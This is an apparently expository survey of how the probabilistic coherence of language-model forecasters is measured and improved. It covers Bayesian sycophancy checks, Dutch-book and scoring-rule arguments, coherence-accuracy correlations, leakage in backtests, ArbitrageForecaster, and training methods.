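*BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. It prompts a model for its own probability estimates, calculates the updated probability they imply, and compares this with the model's actual answer. The comparison is useful because a user's opinion can be real evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a 40% chance, and thinks the user would assert it 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The user's assertion should then raise the probability to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If the model moves to 80%, it has gone further than its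 own estimates justify.

### Revisions should average zero

When a forecaster updates correctly, its expected revision is zero, and a tester can check this without knowing any likelihoods. Before the unemployment figures come out, the forecaster gives the mayor a 40% chance. By its own probabilities, the figures are equally likely to raise that to 60% or lower it to 20%, which average to 40%. This is the ExpEvidence rule applied to future news. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale.

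A forecaster that expects its forecast to rise on average should raise it now. The average change over the possible news, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, must be zero. The forecast can still move when the news arrives, and in the example it is certain to move by 20 points.

A tester can record forecasts on many questions before and after the forecaster sees new evidence. The average revision should be close to zero if the forecaster's expectations about the evidence are accurate, but this average can hide errors that cancel. Suppose forecasts that start at 70% rise to 78% on average, and an equal number that start at 30% fall to 22%. The overall average revision is zero, yet a tester could use the starting forecast to predict the direction of the average revision in each group. A plot of revisions against starting forecasts would slope upward, showing that the forecaster tends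 to become more confident in the outcome it already considered more likely.

When a forecaster updates too little, its next revision tends to go in the same direction. Suppose it moves from 40% to only 50% when unemployment falls. The mayor still wins 60% of the time in such cases, so later news will raise the forecast by ten points on average. If unemployment doesn't fall and the forecast drops only to 30%, later news will lower it by ten points on average. A tester can detect this pattern by comparing each revision with the next one.

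Noise distorts these comparisons. If the first answer is too high by chance, the second will probably be lower, even without new evidence. Suppose the underlying forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and repeated answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 5 points. Regressing the change in forecast on the first answer would then give a slope of about −0.06 from noise alone. Asking each question several times before and after the news, and averaging the answers, reduces this effect.

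The choice of questions can also create a false pattern. In the earlier example, an event has a 20% chance of happening within four years, and its probability falls to about 11% if it hasn't happened after two. The event also has about an 11% chance of happening in the first two years, in which case the forecast rises to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cases average to 20%, as they should. But a tester who looks only at questions still open after two years will see every forecast fall by about nine points and may wrongly conclude that the forecaster started too high.

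## Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower (better) total Brier score in every possible outcome. For example, forecasts of 60% for an event and 60% for its negation score a total of 0.52 whether or not the event happens, while forecasts of 50% and 50% score 0.50.

De Finetti first studied this guarantee, using the Brier score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for all continuous "proper" scoring rules. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance expects a Brier score of 0.24 from saying so and 0.2425, which is worse, from saying 65%. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, exaggerating to 65% would lower the expected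 error from 0.48 to 0.47. The guarantee also fails under that rule. If the forecasts for an event and its negation are both 60%, their total error is 1.00 whether or not the event happens, and no coherent pair gets below 1.00 in both cases. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that condition optimal.

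### Why the guarantee holds

In the geometric picture of the Dutch-book theorem, each possible outcome is a point, and the coherent forecasts fill the region between these points. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. Suppose we move an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent point. From that point, the directions to the old forecast and to any possible outcome are at least 90 degrees apart, because otherwise a small step towards the outcome would bring the point closer to the old forecast. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total score improves by at least the squared length of the move, whichever outcome occurs.

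If the two forecasts in a negation pair sum to 1 + g or 1 − g, moving each by g/2 so that they sum to 1 lowers their total squared error by exactly g²/2. A gap of 0.2 gives a reduction of 0.02, for example from 0.52 to 0.50.

Predd and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two events, one of which implies the other. For example, the events could be a candidate winning by at least 5% of the vote and winning by at least 1%. A forecaster gives them probabilities of 95% and 55%, which is incoherent because the first event can't be more likely than the second. The table compares the total Brier score of these forecasts with the scores of the nearest coherent pair and the coherent pair in Predd and colleagues' example.

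| Outcome | 95% and 55% | 75% and 75% (nearest) | 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5% or more | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| Wins by 1% to 5% | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

Both coherent sets beat the incoherent one in every row, but which coherent set does better depends on the row. This illustrates the second half of the theorem, that no set of forecasts, coherent or not, always does at least as well as a different coherent set. Choosing between coherent sets requires knowing something about the election.

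### A gain for the set, not for each question

The guarantee covers only the total. If the event in the first example happens, moving its forecast from 60% to 50% raises the squared error on that forecast from 0.16 to 0.25. The change can also make one forecast worse on average. If the event really has a 60% chance, the 60% forecast was right, and only the forecast for the negation needed to change.

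Making forecasts coherent can improve scores on negated questions while leaving scores on the original questions almost unchanged. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, GPT-5.1 with web search had a Brier score of 0.152 on a set of questions and 0.176 on their negations, an average of 0.164. The squared gap in its negation pairs averaged 0.047. By the formula above, moving each pair to the nearest coherent pair would lower the average score by 0.012, to 0.152. The two forecasts in a coherent pair have equal squared errors, so both sets of questions would then score 0.152.

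The theorem also doesn't imply that every coherent forecaster is more accurate than every incoherent one. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. A forecaster that gives it 90% and its negation 12% is slightly incoherent, and its expected total score is about 0.18. A forecaster that gives the event 10% and its negation 90% is coherent, but its expected total score is worse, at about 1.46.

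The guaranteed gain is also small. A ten-point gap in a negation pair adds 0.0025 to the Brier score per question, while the scores of different models often differ by 0.02 or more. If coherent models are much more accurate, most of the difference must have another cause. One plausible cause is that a model that understands the world well tends to give answers that are both accurate and compatible with each other.

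### Correlations across fifteen forecasters

Paleka and colleagues looked for a link between coherence and accuracy in 15 forecasters, built from nine 2024 model versions with and without a prompt to reason first. They correlated each forecaster's average violation on a check with its Brier score on the base questions. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

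| Check | Websites, arbitrage | News, arbitrage | Websites, frequentist | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
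| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Cond and CondCond predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions and under both metrics, but Negation did not. Forecasters with smaller negation violations were more accurate on the website questions and somewhat less accurate on the news questions.

These correlations are imprecise because they come from at most 14 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues left out any with a Brier score above 0.25. If those 14 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.81 for the combined news result of 0.49, and from 0.76 to 0.97 for Cond's 0.92. They are not independent, since as many as five of the models appear twice, once with each prompt. The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations for single checks, and the highest of many noisy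 results tends to be too high.

Leaving out the worst forecasters was fair. A weak model that is both inaccurate and incoherent would have raised the correlation between coherence and accuracy while adding little evidence about the better forecasters.

The models' training data also ended at different dates. A model with older data has less information about the summer of 2024, so its Brier score will be worse even if its reasoning is good. A consistency check can't detect this, because out-of-date forecasts can be perfectly consistent with each other. Differences in training dates may therefore have weakened the correlations.

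General ability could have strengthened the correlations between coherence and accuracy. Better models may be more coherent and more accurate without one causing the other, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. They also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The correlations for the combined arbitrage scores were slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, but with so few forecasters the difference could easily be chance. The difference between Cond and MMLU is larger and less likely to be due to chance. Still, when they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to fit certain checks, its accuracy did not reliably improve, as we would expect if general ability were the common cause.

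### The forecaster that always answers 50%

Some checks may track accuracy better than others because of how they score a forecaster that stays close to 50%. Paleka and colleagues mention that a constant 50% passes Paraphrase, ExpEvidence and Negation. It also passes Consequence, AndOr, And and Or, as substituting 0.5 into their conditions shows, so it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails But, Cond and CondCond, with arbitrage scores of 0.17, 0.069 and 0.185. In CondCond, three forecasts of 50% multiply to 12.5%.

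On the news questions, the arbitrage correlations average 0.70 for these three checks and 0.03 for the seven checks that a constant forecast of 50% passes. On the website questions, the averages are 0.63 and 0.41.

No real forecaster in the study gave 50% to everything, but moving probabilities partway toward 50% has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster knows the correct probabilities and moves each of them halfway to 50%. Its Brier score gets worse, but it still passes Negation, Paraphrase, Consequence, AndOr, And and Or exactly, and it usually violates ExpEvidence only slightly. However, if the correct answers to a Cond tuple are 40%, 50% and 20%, it gives 45%, 50% and 35%. The product of the first two is 22.5% rather than 35%, so it fails with a score of 0.019. If forecasters differed only in how far they moved their probabilities toward 50%, accuracy would correlate with scores on But,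 Cond and CondCond and hardly at all with scores on the other checks.

Paleka and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is an inference from the arithmetic and only partly fits the data. The And check correlates with accuracy on both sets of questions, although a pull towards 50% never causes an And failure. On the website questions, Negation, Paraphrase and Consequence also have correlations above 0.5, while the But check has only 0.20 under the arbitrage metric. The But check's correlation is 0.67 under the frequentist metric, which suggests that a few extreme answers may have distorted its arbitrage average. A pull towards 50% could explain much of the pattern on the news questions, but not all the results in the table.

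Paleka and colleagues published all their forecasts, which could be used to test this explanation. If it is right, the advantage of the three checks should shrink once the comparison controls for each forecaster's average distance from 50%.

The combined scores have the same weakness. A forecaster that always answers 50% gets an average arbitrage score of 0.042 over the ten checks, whatever the questions are. That is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.06 that OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, scored on both sets.

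### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Coherence and accuracy are similarly linked in newer models, though in narrower settings. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on stock returns and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy, although the models hardly differed in accuracy.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared answers from the same model, which removes differences in general ability between models. Each prompt contained records from which the model had to infer a hidden factor. The test checked the ExpEvidence rule, under which a model's probability for an event should match the average of its probabilities for each possible value of that factor, weighted by how likely each value was. Each query had an exact correct probability. Seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, answered 1,590 prompts each. These two were the most coherent, with average gaps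 of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about two and three percentage points near 50%.

In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. A user who doesn't know the truth could therefore treat a large gap as a warning about a particular answer.

Part of this link is automatic, because the gap is the difference between the error in the direct answer and the error in the answer calculated from the separate cases. A large gap therefore requires at least one large error. If the two errors were independent, equally large on average and normally distributed, the size of the gap would correlate at about 0.46 with the size of the direct answer's error. Potash's results are close to that. They support using gaps as warnings, but they don't show that coherent reasoning makes answers more accurate. The problems also had exact answers that followed from the prompt,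 which few real-world questions have.

Potash found that forecasters almost always passed simpler checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 1. Every model also scored close to perfect on Prophet Arena's mutual exclusivity check. A check that every forecaster passes can't help in choosing between them, so the checks that best predicted accuracy in 2024 may not be the most useful ones now.

#### How accurate the models are

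In recent results, models differ so little in accuracy that they are hard to rank by any method. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or other context. On the later half of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes for every question would have scored about 0.216. The newer versions were no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.1 by 0.009, a small but statistically significant difference.

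Models with access to current information can forecast some subjects as well as markets do. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview forecast 104 football matches two hours before kick-off and scored 0.497, against 0.498 for bookmakers' closing odds. These scores are on a different scale because each match has three possible results. Giving each result a probability of one third would score 0.667. The scores of the seven models tested did not differ significantly, and their forecasts were very similar.

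GPT-5.1's score of 0.152 comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data series. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the benchmark's early reference scores as 0.096 for expert human forecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for the leading models. The newer test used different questions, and a Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so GPT-5.1's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that forecasting has got worse.

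When models are this close in accuracy, distinguishing them takes many resolved questions. Li, Li and Cong used about 1,500 to compare the two Opus versions. Consistency tests can distinguish models much faster, but a clear difference in coherence may correspond to a negligible difference in accuracy.

### Leaked outcomes in tests on past questions

Instead of testing consistency, researchers can ask a model about events that have already happened. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026) warn that such tests are hard to trust because of "temporal leakage", in which the model gets information from after the supposed forecasting date. They also question how far good test results carry over to real forecasting.

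Outcomes can leak to a model most directly through its training data. They can also leak through search, since the model may find a page written after the event. For the GPT-5.1 test, the researchers used only questions released after the model's training data ended, limited search to pages published and last updated before each question's release, and blocked prediction-market sites. A question's wording can also hint at the outcome, so when GPT-4o wrote questions from news articles for the 2024 consistency study, it was instructed not to hint that they were written after the event.

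Such precautions are easy to get wrong. Li, Li and Cong assume that no model's training data included the outcomes of questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. But the cutoffs they list for three of the four Claude models are later than that date. Sonnet 4.6's is January 2026, so its training data could include some of those outcomes.

The models' scores show no obvious sign that they had memorized outcomes. Sonnet 4.6 did no better on these questions than Opus 4.1, whose listed cutoff is March 2025. All four Claude models did slightly worse on questions that resolved before 2025, although those outcomes were the most likely to be in their training data. Memorization may still have affected particular questions. Heavily traded questions were no harder than others if they resolved before 2025, but were harder if they resolved later, as expected if the models had memorized famous outcomes.

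Leakage could also make coherence look like a better guide to accuracy than it is. A model that has memorized an outcome can give probabilities close to 0% or 100% on every related question, which gives it a good Brier score and few violations. A model that hasn't memorized the outcome will do worse on both, so the correlation would reflect memorization rather than forecasting skill. The 2024 correlations should be free of this problem because all the events happened after the models' training data ended.

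A live benchmark such as Prophet Arena avoids leaked outcomes by recording forecasts before events resolve. It adds 20 events a day, but it can't score forecasts until the outcomes are known, which takes too long for questions about the 2030s.

### Three thousand checks that resolve by 2028

For longer horizons, Paleka and colleagues built a benchmark from 900 questions that resolve by January 1, 2028. The questions include whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row and whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. They made 300 tuples from these questions for each of the ten checks, or 3,000 in total.

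The benchmark can rank forecasters by coherence immediately. It has no recorded outcomes to leak, so a model whose training data happened to include the questions doesn't automatically gain an advantage. A developer could still train a model to pass the checks, and Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret in a future version.

It is much less certain whether ranking forecasters by coherence also ranks them by accuracy. The correlations come from questions that resolved within a few months, and the researchers hypothesize that they also hold over several years. They ran only one forecaster, GPT-4o with reasoning, on the benchmark, so there is no correlation for the 2028 questions yet.

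A forecaster that always answers 50% also does too well here. It would pass 2,100 of the 3,000 tuples. Its average arbitrage score of 0.042 is worse than GPT-4o's 0.029, but its frequentist score would be 0.167, slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.172. Anyone using the benchmark should therefore report the checks separately and give particular weight to But, Cond and CondCond. Publishing how far each forecaster's answers are from 50% would also help, though answers far from 50% can still be wrong.

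Comparing old and new models also requires care, because Paleka and colleagues wrote the questions as of October 1, 2024, and the training data for a 2026 model covers two more years of events. The newer model may give more extreme answers because some of the questions are nearly settled, and that changes how easy the checks are to pass.

The benchmark could eventually test whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate. If researchers record many forecasters' answers to the 900 base questions before 2028, they can later compare the forecasters' Brier scores with the violations measured at the start. This would be the first check of the correlation over several years on these questions, and no forecaster could have known the outcomes when it answered, except on questions that were already settled.

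## Making forecasts coherent: prompting, adjustment and training

More coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but making a particular forecaster more coherent may not make it more accurate. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, adjusting the answers afterwards and training the model. These methods usually improved coherence on the checks they targeted, but accuracy sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

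### Prompts that make the model consider both sides

Fluri and colleagues expected that some prompt would improve a model's results on at least one check. They wanted to know whether the improvement would carry over to other checks, because a developer can train and test a model on only a limited number of them.

One prompt told the model to write out the opposite question first and then answer both together. The model should then reason about the same pair of questions whichever one the tester asks. Another prompt told the model to rewrite the question in a standard wording and answer that version. If four paraphrases all led to the same standard wording, the four answers should agree.

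The table gives the share of strong violations (scores above 0.2) at temperature 0.

| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question first | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard wording first | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question first | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
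| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard wording first | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

Having the models write the opposite question first reduced negation violations but increased paraphrase violations in both models. Bayes' rule violations rose in GPT-4 and fell in the other model. GPT-4's increases amount to five more paraphrase questions out of 104 and five more Bayes' rule sets out of 51, so either could be due to chance. Fluri and colleagues treat the results as slight evidence that improving performance on one check does not necessarily improve consistency in general.

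The standard-wording prompt did not help even with paraphrases. The models did not always produce the same standard wording, and the researchers suspect that the extra instructions also confused them. GPT-3.5-turbo did improve on the two checks that the prompt was not meant to help.

### Adjusting the answers with ArbitrageForecaster

When a program calculates the arbitrage metric, it also finds the prices to which the trader would move the market, and those prices are coherent. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that uses these prices as forecasts. It wraps around an existing forecaster and handles a question in four steps:

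1. It writes the related questions for a check, such as the question's negation.
2. It puts each question to the existing forecaster separately.
3. It calculates the coherent prices to which a trader would move the answers.
4. It returns the price for the original question and discards the others.

Suppose the existing forecaster gives an event 80% and its negation 60%. The second forecast implies a 40% chance of the event. ArbitrageForecaster averages 80% and 40% on the log-odds scale, which gives 62% for the event. It would give the negation 38%.

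It can also apply several checks in turn. The running forecast gets more weight as it combines more answers, so that the last check doesn't have too much influence. The 62% already combines two answers, so if a paraphrase then gets 50%, the 62% has twice the weight of the 50%. The result is 58%, the same as averaging 80%, 40% and 50% equally on the log-odds scale.

#### Why one pass is not enough

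ArbitrageForecaster returns coherent prices within each set of questions, but its answers to separate questions can still be inconsistent, because it builds a new set for every question it receives and the sets can differ. Suppose the existing forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster answers the original question by combining 50% and 60%, which gives about 55%. It answers the first paraphrase by combining 60% and 70%, which gives about 65%, so the two answers are still about ten points apart.

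This problem is less severe for negation because negating a question twice usually gives something close to the original question. Starting from either the question or its negation therefore leads to nearly the same pair of answers.

Applying ArbitrageForecaster to its own output makes its answers to paraphrases more consistent. At depth 2, it combines the 55% and the 65%, which together draw on three wordings, with the middle one counted twice. At depth 4, it draws on five wordings with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The answer to the first paraphrase draws on four of the same five wordings, so the two answers are closer. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the answers converge to limits strictly between 0% and 100% as the depth increases, the violation shrinks to zero.

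Applying all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further level of recursion multiplies that number by 49, so depth 4 takes about 5.8 million calls. Even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, the researchers estimate that each question costs about $0.02 at depth 1 and $2,500 at depth 4. The conditional checks also can't be applied recursively, because this would produce questions such as "P given (Q given R)", which have no meaning in probability theory. The researchers therefore tested only Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. For ExpEvidence, instead of using recursion, they repeated the adjustment up to four times with a new related question each time.

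#### Results for GPT-4o-mini

The table shows average arbitrage scores and Brier scores on the news questions. Lower is better throughout.

| Adjustment | Negation | Paraphrase | ExpEvidence | Cond | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, depth 4 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, depth 4 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
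| Negation and Paraphrase, depth 4 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence, four times | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment improved results on the check it targeted. The negation adjustment cut the negation score by almost 90%, but it raised the average score across all ten checks by half and made the forecasts less accurate. The share of And checks that failed rose from 20% to 65%.

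One possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini has trouble with the negations of combined events. Suppose it gives P 15% and "P and Q" 10%, which is coherent. It also gives "not P" 85%, so the adjustment leaves P at 15%. But when asked the harder question of whether P and Q will not both happen, it answers 50% instead of 90%. The adjustment then raises "P and Q" from 10% to 25%, which is more than P itself, so the And check fails. The same error would also increase violations of Cond, CondCond and But, all of which did increase.

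Adjusting with ExpEvidence lowered the average score on all ten checks and improved the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.173. Suppose a forecaster gives a mayor a 50% chance of re-election, but its answers about unemployment imply 40%. The adjustment moves the 50% towards 40% to account for something the original forecast may have left out. Paleka and colleagues had expected this to help but do not consider the evidence clear. They suggest comparing the adjustment with a model that simply considers the related questions before answering. Averaging could also explain part of the gain, since each adjusted forecast combines several answers.

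#### How a coherent pair can include a worse forecast

The loss of accuracy from the negation adjustment is consistent with the theorem that some coherent set always scores better than an incoherent one, because the theorem concerns the total score across the event and its negation. In the example with 80% and 60%, suppose the event happens. Adjusting the forecasts to 62% and 38% raises the squared error on the event from 0.04 to 0.14 but lowers the squared error on the negation from 0.36 to 0.14. The total falls from 0.40 to 0.29, but a tester who scores only the original question would see only the increase in error.

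Paleka and colleagues scored only the original questions. If GPT-4o-mini forecast these more accurately than their negations, combining the two forecasts would make the scored one less accurate. Another model, GPT-5.1, did forecast original questions more accurately than their negations.

ArbitrageForecaster also guarantees a better logarithmic score, but it can worsen the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to an event and 50% to its negation, and the event doesn't happen. The adjusted forecasts are 91% and 9%. The total logarithmic score improves by 0.51, because it penalizes a wrong forecast of 99% much more than one of 91%. But the total squared error rises from 1.23 to 1.65. A developer who cares about the Brier score should instead use the coherent forecasts closest to the originals in Euclidean distance, which guarantees a lower total squared error.

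### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

Adjusting forecasts to the nearest coherent set treats every answer as equally reliable. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gives the example of a forecaster that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. The nearest coherent pair is 45% for both. If the right answers are 50% and 40%, the adjustment improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse, because that forecast was already right.

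The two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which case applies, but the reasoning behind them might be. The reasoning for one forecast may be mostly about the party's internal politics, and the reasoning for the other mostly about the economy and the polls. The study therefore trained a small model to read the reasoning for all the related forecasts and revise each one.

#### Question clusters and training

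The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with web search. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of related ones:

- the question's negation
- where possible, other outcomes that together with the original cover every possibility exactly once
- a chain of easier and harder versions, such as different vote margins

Clusters contained about seven questions on average. A language model removed faulty sets, and the researchers then checked 50 of the approved sets of each type by hand and found no errors. The true error rate for each type is probably below 5.8%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors.

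GPT-5.1 forecast every question in the cluster separately and gave its reasons. The researchers then showed all the questions, forecasts and reasons to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and asked whether a particular event would happen. The revised forecast is Qwen's probability of "yes" as the next word, divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no".

They trained this model to minimize three quantities with about equal weight:

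- **Accuracy:** the Brier score on the original questions.
- **Distance from GPT-5.1:** the average squared change from the original forecasts.
- **Incoherence:** the squared gap between the sum of the forecasts and 1 for negations and full sets of outcomes, plus the size of any reversals in the chains.

The test used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench that came out between May 10 and July 5, 2026, after the release of the Qwen model, so the model can't have learned the outcomes in training. The results average the scores for 243 prediction-market questions and 1,344 questions from public data series, weighting the two groups equally.

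| Measure | GPT-5.1 | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, original questions | 0.152 | 0.138 | −9% |
| Brier score, negated questions | 0.176 | 0.141 | −20% |
| Squared gap, negation | 0.047 | 0.005 | −89% |
| Squared gap, full sets of outcomes | 0.224 | 0.022 | −90% |
| Reversals in chains | 0.019 | 0.003 | −83% |

The original questions improved along with their negations, unlike with the negation adjustment of GPT-4o-mini.

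#### Comparison with simpler methods

The next table compares the method with five alternatives. Sum violations cover negations and full sets of outcomes together.

| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision from reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Moving forecasts towards the cluster's average | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
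| Moving forecasts away from 50% | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make them coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last row shows a method that a user might naturally try. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 the questions, its own forecasts and a list of the required sums and orderings, but not its earlier reasoning. The revised forecasts met every requirement but were less accurate than the originals.

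Averaging ten runs is a stronger alternative to training. The trained model had a better Brier score, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Its clear advantage was in coherence. A developer could also average ten runs of every question in the cluster and then move to the nearest coherent forecasts. This combination, which is not among the five alternatives, would give exact coherence and perhaps similar accuracy, but it would require about 70 forecasts per question.

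The ten-run averages also show how much of GPT-5.1's incoherence came from random variation between runs. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance due to this noise to a tenth but leaves any persistent contradiction unchanged. The squared negation gap fell from 0.047 to 0.011, which implies that noise made up about 85% of the original gap. For full sets of outcomes, the squared gap fell only from 0.224 to 0.176, so noise made up about a quarter. Averaging repeated answers would therefore remove most of the negation error, but the probabilities for a full set of outcomes would still add up to well above or below 1.

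#### Where the accuracy came from

The study also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Brier score | Sum violations | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related ones | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 instead of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
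| No reasoning, only questions and forecasts | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

Removing the penalty for incoherence did not reduce accuracy, and neither did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same one. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the accuracy gain. The gain therefore seems to come from training a model on real outcomes to weigh several lines of reasoning, whether or not they concern related questions. The penalty made the forecasts much more coherent without measurably reducing accuracy, but these results do not show that coherence itself made the forecasts more accurate.

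The method also covers only three kinds of relation and no conditional questions. The test measured coherence only on the kinds of relation whose violations the training penalized. The method makes forecasts coherent only within a cluster, and the researchers say they can't extend it to large numbers of related forecasts because of cost and running time.

### Recovering probabilities from inside the model

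A language model's internal representations may contain more coherent probabilities than its answers do. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tested this idea in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), using questions about dice, for which the right answers are known. For each question, they took an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, from the last layer of Gemma-2-9b, a small open-weight model.

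Their method compresses the embedding to ten numbers and learns to rebuild the original from them. It also learns to produce the embedding of the opposite question by changing the sign of the first number and leaving the other nine alone. The first number therefore has to capture what differs between "the die shows 5" and "the die shows something else". The log-odds of an event and its negation also differ only in sign, so Zhu and colleagues read the first number as log-odds and convert it to a probability. The method uses neither the true probabilities nor Gemma's stated ones.

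On 480 new dice questions, the average gap between 1 and the sum of a pair's probabilities fell from 0.137 for the stated probabilities to 0.038 for the recovered ones. Accuracy did not improve. The mean squared error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.101 for the recovered ones, but the difference was not significant.

Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by their sum is much simpler and improved coherence more, reducing the average gap to 0.002 with about the same error as the recovered probabilities. Zhu and colleagues call the two methods statistically indistinguishable in coherence, although the confidence intervals they report (0.031 to 0.045 and −0.002 to 0.006) do not overlap. But once trained, the embedding method needs only one question to produce a probability, whereas dividing by the sum needs answers to both questions.

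Researchers can measure accuracy exactly on dice problems, but these problems are much simpler than forecasts. The probability of rolling a 5 follows from the question alone, while an election forecast depends on evidence outside the question.

### Training against a Dutch book

Adjusting answers after the fact requires extra computation for every forecast. A developer could instead train the model so that its first answers are coherent. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed Dutch-book profit as a training penalty. The developer would ask the model about events made from known cases, such as the combinations of rain in Boston and rain in New York, and train it to reduce the profit of the best Dutch book against its answers. The developer can calculate this penalty without knowing whether it rained.

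For example, if a model gives an event and its negation 60% each, the guaranteed profit is 10 cents per dollar staked. Lowering both forecasts by one point reduces the profit to 9 cents, so training pushes both down until they add up to 100%. The penalty is then zero, even if 50% is a poor forecast. Andrews therefore presents such penalties as an addition to other training signals, not a replacement. The paper contains no training experiment.

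#### Why ordinary training leaves contradictions

Dragonevskiy argues that language models will stay incoherent without a penalty of this kind, however much data they see. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and writes formally 80% of the time, and half from an author who denies it and writes formally 20% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 80% when the question is formal and 20% when it is informal. If a ticket pays $1 when the claim is true, a trader can buy one from the model for 20 cents, sell one back for 80 cents, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

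Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that style is evidence in the training text, where it helps identify the author. But a user who asks a question informally gives no evidence about the answer. Training on the next word never compares the model's answers to the same question asked in two styles, so it does not train the model to make them agree.

#### Experiments with a trader

Dragonevskiy also ran experiments with models of 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, using statements of fact instead of forecasts. Before training, a trader could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked by exploiting negations and differences in question format. Training against the best possible trader cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, and the improvement carried over to a more complex pattern not used in training. But half of the runs produced a model that gave uninformative answers.

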